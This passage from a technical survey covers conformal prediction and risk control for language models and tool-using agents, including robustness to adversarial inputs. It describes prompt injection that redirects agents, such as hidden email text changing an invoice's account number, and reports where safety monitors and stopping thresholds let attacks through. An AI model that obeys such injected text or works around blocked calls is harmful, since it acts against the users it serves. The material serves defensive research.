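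Calculating the worst-case score is difficult because software cannot try every allowed change. Many methods use *randomized smoothing*, which averages the score over many randomly altered copies of the input. A small change to the input has a limited effect on this average, so a formula can bound the worst case. In *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) reduced the number of copies from about 10,000 per image to 150. In *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025) then needed only one, because they bounded the effect of an input change on the whole conformal procedure instead of on each score. For losses other than yes-or-no errors, robust conformal risk control requires the worst-case loss for every calibration case. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes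 finding these losses as a certification problem in itself.

*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) avoids sampling by using networks whose output can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, an earlier smoothing method returned all 1,000 labels for every image, the equivalent of a filter that deletes everything. The Lipschitz-bounded method returned an average of 111 labels, with 97.4% coverage against a 90% target.

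A developer can also keep the ordinary prediction sets and calculate how far an attack could reduce their coverage. Massena and colleagues derived a bound on this loss that holds for attacks of every size at once, with a chosen confidence. It requires a second labelled dataset, separate from the calibration data. They found that two earlier papers had reused the calibration data instead, which made those papers' bounds invalid.

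### Calibrating on attacked data

If a developer can predict the attack, a simpler approach is to apply it to the calibration data. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, tested this on images from ten categories with a 90% target. During calibration, the attack could change each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255. The table shows coverage when the attack on the test images was weaker, equally strong or stronger:

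| Attack strength in training | Coverage, weaker attack (2) | Coverage, equal attack (8) | Coverage, stronger attack (14) | Labels per set, equal attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 89.3% | 85.2% | 8.0 |
| 8 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 89.9% | 2.7 |
| 12 | 70.7% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 1.1 |

When the model wasn't trained on attacked images, calibration came close to the target only by including eight of the ten labels in the prediction sets. Training on attacked images made the sets much smaller. But the model with the smallest sets did far worse when the attack was weaker than expected, which contradicts Qian and Xing's prediction that coverage falls as the attack gets stronger. The model may have learned to use traces of the attack as clues to the correct label. If so, its small sets are weak evidence of how it would handle a different attack.

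### Can a limit on changes work for text?

Most of these methods depend on an image's correct label staying the same after a small change. Text has no equally natural measure of a small change. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies text classifiers against a limited number of word substitutions, using randomized smoothing with words of similar meaning. But replacing the single word "1877" with "1878" makes a true claim false, and a paraphrase can change every word without changing the meaning. A guarantee against limited substitutions also doesn't cover an adversary who adds a whole passage or a set of messages from peers.

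Generated answers add another difficulty, because changing one word can affect every later word. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) explains that certificates for classifiers count any change in the output as a failure, although many different wordings are harmless. It instead certifies that an adversary who alters a limited amount of training data cannot make the model produce a particular harmful output. With a claim filter, an attack might add new claims to the answer, and a bound on the original claims' scores would not cover them. Massena and colleagues' approach is also hard to transfer because it requires a limit on how fast the network's output can change, and they note that attention-based networks, the usual design for language models, generally have no such limit.

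Counting sources may be more practical than measuring changes in wording. Suppose a model writes its answer before the software retrieves anything. The software then checks each retrieved passage separately and scores each claim by the number of passages that support it. If an adversary controls at most two of ten passages, planted text can raise a false claim's score by at most two, so a developer whose ordinary threshold is three could raise it to five and keep the guarantee. This works only if the limit of two is realistic. In the main retrieval experiment, most of the retrieved passages were planted for more than half of the questions, and a threshold high enough to allow for that would delete almost every claim.

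## Does the guarantee carry over to agents that act in many steps?

An agent is a language model that works on a task in steps. It calls tools, such as a search engine, an email program or a payment system, and uses each result to choose its next action. It usually ends by writing a report, which a claim filter can treat like any other answer. If complete tasks are exchangeable, including everything the agent did before writing the report, then by the ranking argument the probability that the filtered report contains a false claim is still at most α.

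This guarantee covers the agent's report, not its actions. Suppose an agent emails a customer's contract to the wrong person and then truthfully reports where it sent it. Every claim in the report is true, so the filter has no error to remove. A false claim does no harm if the software deletes it before anyone reads it, but the software has to stop a harmful action before it happens. Some actions are easier to undo than others. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts opening the wrong file, which the agent can close, with sending an email to the wrong recipient.

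### How errors add up

If a report contains 200 claims, each true with probability 99.9%, and the errors are independent, the probability that the whole report is correct is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. A conformal filter accounts for this accumulation of errors because it is calibrated on whole reports, but separate guarantees for each step of a task do not.

Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, each with a 95% guarantee. If each step fails in 5% of runs and failures are independent, all 20 steps succeed with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. But the guarantees don't imply independence. If the same 5% of runs fail at every step, the other 95% have no failures. If every failure falls in a different run, 20 × 5% = 100% of runs contain a failure. The union bound adds the failure probabilities and covers this worst case, so it gives no guarantee that all 20 steps will ever succeed together.

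For a 90% guarantee over a whole 20-step task, the union bound requires an error rate of at most 0.5% at each step. Each step then needs at least 199 calibration examples, for a total of at least 3,980 labelled steps.

A stronger guarantee at each step, one that holds among the runs in which all earlier steps succeeded, helps only a little. Li (2026) shows in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* that it lets developers multiply the steps' success probabilities. With 20 steps and a 90% target, this raises the permitted error rate per step from 0.50% to 0.53% and lowers the minimum number of examples per step from 199 to 190.

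Li tested the union bound on a two-step security system that classifies network traffic and then identifies the type of attack. With a 90% target for both steps together, coverage averaged 92.7% over six models and two datasets. When Li calibrated a classifier on one dataset and applied it to traffic from the other, the prediction sets always missed the correct label, even in a case where the classifier's first guess was right 78% of the time. At least 96% of the sets were empty, so an operator could have noticed the problem without labels.

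### Why steps are not exchangeable

An agent's first step starts from the user's request, and each later step starts from what the earlier ones produced. Swapping two steps would change their joint probability, so a threshold calibrated on a mixture of steps has no guarantee for the next one. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) identified this problem in *Robots That Ask For Help*, where a robot uses a language model to plan and its own actions affect which situations it meets later.

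A filter inside the agent adds more feedback. Suppose an agent keeps notes while researching Titan, and the software filters them before the agent rereads them. If the filter deletes the discovery date, the agent may search for it again, find a different page and write claims it would not otherwise have written. Runs recorded without the filter don't show this behaviour.

Calibration also becomes harder because each threshold can lead to different later steps. Labelling the claims once is no longer enough, and the developer may have to run the agent again for each threshold. Systems with several agents have a similar problem because one agent's messages can change another's scores, as unanimous wrong answers from peers did in the previous section.

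### Using whole tasks for calibration

The guarantee carries over if complete runs are exchangeable, even if the steps within a run depend on each other. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) states this as a theorem for agents that search and call tools. The reasoning is the same as for an answer whose claims depend on each other. Exchangeability requires tasks from the same source and an agent that works in the same way throughout. If the agent remembers earlier tasks, its runs may not be exchangeable, because later runs can depend on earlier ones.

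Ren and colleagues used whole tasks in this way for their robots. If a user asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls, one of them metal, the model lists possible actions and gives each a probability. The software keeps the actions at or above a threshold, and a person chooses if more than one remains. The calibration score of a task is the lowest probability the model gave the correct action at any step. If the correct actions in a three-step task had probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, the score is 0.4, and any threshold up to 0.4 would have kept the correct action at every step.

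One threshold then has the chosen probability of keeping the correct action at every step of a new task. The feedback doesn't break the guarantee because the calibration tasks follow the correct actions throughout. A new task does too, as long as the correct action is among those kept and the person picks it, so the guarantee assumes that the person always chooses correctly. Ren and colleagues calibrated on 400 scenarios, and their robots needed 10–24% less help than robots using the comparison methods.

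Most software agents can't ask a person at every doubtful step, but a separate program can stop them. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) gives each proposed action a risk score and ends the run before the first action that scores above a threshold. The loss is 1 if the agent did any listed harm before the stop and 0 otherwise. Letting a run continue longer can't lower this loss, so conformal risk control can keep the probability of harm in a new run to at most α, averaged over calibration sets.

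Developers can find the threshold by replaying recorded runs, because the program doesn't affect the agent before stopping it. If the program also issued warnings, edited prompts or triggered retries, it could change the agent's later actions, and developers would have to collect new runs.

Yu and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which web pages, emails and other tool results contain hidden instructions meant to redirect the agent. They recorded 984 runs for each of two 14-billion-parameter models and calibrated on half of them. The average rate of harm stayed within every limit shown, but at strict limits the program stopped almost every run, especially with Qwen3.

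Another method limits the share of *steps* that are harmful. One harmful action in a 20-step run is 5% of the steps, so a 5% limit can hold even if every run includes a harmful action. In the experiment, this method stayed within its limit, but at three of the four settings shown, the share of runs with harm was the same as with no protection (13% or 23%).

The risk score also has to account for earlier steps. Whether an outgoing email leaks data may depend on a file the agent read ten steps before. Suppose 20% of runs would end in a leak and the score doesn't separate these from harmless runs. Keeping leaks to 5% of runs then requires blocking at least 1 − 0.05/0.20 = 75% of the harmless emails too, by Yu and colleagues' formula.

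Checking only the final answer misses such problems. Opoku and Banahene built a retrieval test from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and made retrieval harder after calibration. With an 8% limit, a threshold on the final answer's score accepted failed runs 31.7% of the time. A whole-run score reduced this to almost zero but rejected 68% of runs instead of 45%. In a second test, with an agent that also checked its sources, the whole-run score reduced accepted failures from 12.2% to 1.0% and rejected slightly fewer runs.

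The theorem doesn't cover these results, since the data changed after calibration. Opoku and Banahene offer an allowance for such changes. In one test, its median was 67.5 percentage points, while the observed failure rate was 0.3%. A developer can use an allowance that large as a warning that conditions have changed, but not as a useful limit on the failure rate.

A 10% target for the whole task can be met with as few as nine labelled runs, whereas splitting that target evenly across 20 steps requires at least 199 labelled examples for each step. However, someone has to check each run from beginning to end. To calibrate a stopping rule, the developer also needs runs in which nothing stops the agent, so that any harm can occur. For an agent that makes payments, this means using a simulation, and the guarantee then applies to the real service only if real runs are exchangeable with simulated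 ones.

An agent could also plan in a simulation before it acts, as *Conf-Gen* (2026) suggests for tasks such as booking a hotel. Its software selects a set of simulated runs that, with a chosen probability, contains at least one that a language model judge counts as a success. But the agent can book only one hotel, and it can't tell from the set which run is the good one. The sets of candidate answers that Quach and colleagues build have the same limitation.

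### Confidence during long runs

Good confidence estimates for individual steps don't necessarily give a good estimate for the task. Lin and colleagues show this with a two-step task in which one coin toss decides both steps. If both steps succeed on heads, the task succeeds half the time. If the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the task always fails. A confidence of 50% at each step is perfectly calibrated in both cases, but multiplying the two gives 25%, which is wrong both times. For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes,

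P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)].

For the coin this is ¼ + ρ/4, which is ½ when ρ = 1 and 0 when ρ = −1.

Their survey covers 120 papers and includes experiments with four models. Two models answered questions from HotpotQA in at most six steps, and two did simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) in at most 50. At every step, the agent estimated the probability that it would complete the task. The last two columns show how far the average estimate was above or below the actual success rate of the runs that reached those steps, in percentage points:

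| Task and model | Tasks completed | Early steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5 32B | 66% | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| HotpotQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | +24.5 | +60.8 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5 9B | 51% | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| ALFWorld, Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | +30.1 | +83.2 |

All four models were overconfident late in their runs, although the late figure for Gemini comes from only 13 estimates. An average over all steps can hide this overconfidence. For Qwen2.5, a single correction fitted to all the steps reduced the overall calibration error from 12.5 to 2.8 percentage points, but the corrected estimates at steps four to six were still 26 to 41 points too high.

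Agents are overconfident late in a run partly because long runs are often the ones going badly. Qwen2.5 succeeded in 77% of the runs that ended after three steps but only 13% of those that lasted six, and its confidence estimates didn't fall nearly enough to match. On the household tasks, a simple formula that used only the step number separated successes from failures better than the agents' own estimates did. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the formula scored 0.76 for Qwen3.5 and 0.77 for Llama, while the agents' estimates scored 0.53 and 0.29. Llama's estimates scored below chance because they tended to be higher in runs that failed.

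The household simulator can calculate how far the agent is from its goal, so Lin and colleagues could count a step as wrong if it increased that distance. Among runs with an error, the first error came about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5 and a fifth of the way through for Llama. Both models' confidence in that action averaged about 85%. In about 60% of these runs, the agent later recovered the lost distance, but only 8–10% of the runs succeeded.

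Errors also tended to cluster in the same runs. Multiplying Qwen3.5's success rates at each of the first 20 steps, which assumes that errors are independent, predicts that 49% of runs will have no wrong step, but the actual figure was 62%. Multiplying a model's *stated* confidences can instead overestimate success. On chains of four unrelated questions, Qwen2.5's stated confidences implied that 65–91% of chains would be entirely correct, depending on the test, but only 29–42% were.

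### Staying close to a safe policy

A *policy* gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. Training an agent to perform better changes its policy, so data from the old policy no longer represent what the agent will do. Prinster and colleagues' *Conformal Policy Control* limits the expected loss from the new policy's next action by restricting how much that policy can differ from an older one known to be safe.

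Write π₀ for the safe policy and π for the new one. The restricted policy chooses action a with a probability proportional to

min(π(a), β·π₀(a)).

Suppose the safe policy chooses action A 90% of the time and B 10%, while the new policy chooses A 40% and B 60%. A never breaks a rule and B breaks one half the time, so the safe policy breaks a rule 5% of the time and the new one 30%. With β = 1, the two terms are 0.4 for A and 0.1 for B, so the restricted policy chooses A 80% of the time and B 20%, and breaks a rule 10% of the time. With β = 2, it breaks a rule about 17% of the time.

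A developer doesn't know how risky B is, so the method estimates the loss from past actions, giving more weight to those that the restricted policy would choose more often. This is the same reweighting used for changes in the mix of questions, except that the developer can calculate the ratios from the two policies instead of estimating them from new data. The software starts with a very small β, which gives the safe policy, and raises it until a cautious estimate of the loss would exceed α.

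The theorem assumes that the safe policy already meets the target, that the developer can calculate each policy's action probabilities, and that the distribution of situations doesn't change. It limits the expected loss to

α + max(α, B−α)·ε,

where B is now the largest possible loss and ε measures how much β would change, in relative terms, if one calibration case replaced another. With α = 0.1, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 14.5%. The exact weights take too long to compute, so Prinster and colleagues approximated them in their experiments.

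In one experiment, a program chose which data to learn from on three datasets while avoiding forbidden records. The method kept violations at the 20% target, and prediction errors still fell. In another, a small language model proposed sequences in a simulated protein design task. Without the method, over 80% of its proposals soon became unusable. The method improved the results when the limit on unusable proposals was above 60%. A limit that high is sensible when a bad proposal only wastes a test, but it would be far too lenient for an agent that makes payments or sends emails.

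The guarantee applies to one action at a time. If each of 20 actions has an expected violation rate of 10%, the expected number of violations is two. An agent's actions also change the situations it faces next, which conflicts with the assumption that situations are stable. In principle, a developer could treat a whole run as a single action by multiplying the ratios of the new policy's probability to the old one's at each step. But if the new policy were 1.5 times as likely as the old one to take each of 20 actions, the ratio for the run would be about 3,300, and a few calibration runs could dominate the estimate.

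### Separate limits for parts of a tool call

Even a single action can contain parts with very different risks. When an agent pays an invoice, hidden text in an email might change the account number. The same email can legitimately affect the wording of a reply. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, therefore sort the fields of each tool call by role, such as target (a recipient or account), credential, command or content. For each role r, they limit

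V(r) = P(an attack changed the field and the software allowed it | the field has role r).

The software scores each field higher when its value resembles untrusted text more than the user's request, then uses conformal risk control to calibrate a separate threshold for each role. A single limit for all fields would protect rare roles poorly. Targets made up about 12% of the fields, so a 1% limit on all fields could allow violations in 1%/0.12, or about 8%, of targets. On one benchmark with a 10% limit on all fields, violations occurred in only 2.9% of fields, but the software let through every attacked target.

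Rahman and colleagues replayed recorded runs from six models under attack. These are the averages:

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed if flagged calls are blocked | Tasks completed if flagged fields revert to trusted values | Harmless fields blocked or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0% |
| One conformal limit for all fields | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
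| Fixed threshold for each field | 2.1% | 27.2% | 32.3% | 6.6% |
| Conformal limit for each role | 0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

The limits for each role stopped every attack, but blocking flagged calls also cut the share of completed tasks by more than two thirds. The fixed threshold let through 2.1% of attacks and interfered much less with tasks. On new models and attacks, without recalibration, fixed thresholds for each role did as well as conformal ones, so most of the robustness came from separating the roles.

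V(r) also depends on how common attacks are. In the benchmarks, 85–94% of target fields were attacked. If only 1% were, a system with no defence would meet a 1% limit. Rahman and colleagues describe a version calibrated only on attacked fields, which avoids this problem.

Rare roles need more data than the benchmarks supply. No calibration set had more than 22 credential fields, too few for a 1% limit, so the researchers combined credentials with targets and commands. The guarantee covers the combined group, and credentials alone could have a higher error rate.

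The guarantee also assumes that fields with the same role are exchangeable, and it applies to one field at a time. If each task has ten target fields, a 1% limit on each field allows a violation in up to 10% of tasks. Rahman and colleagues suggest a stricter loss that counts a run as a failure if any field with a given role is both changed by an attack and allowed. Calibrating on whole runs with this loss would give a guarantee for the task, but only for that role and that kind of error. The agent could still choose the wrong tool, leave out a necessary action or act in the wrong order. Replaying old runs also can't show what the agent would do after the software blocked a call. For example, it might try to reach the same account another way.
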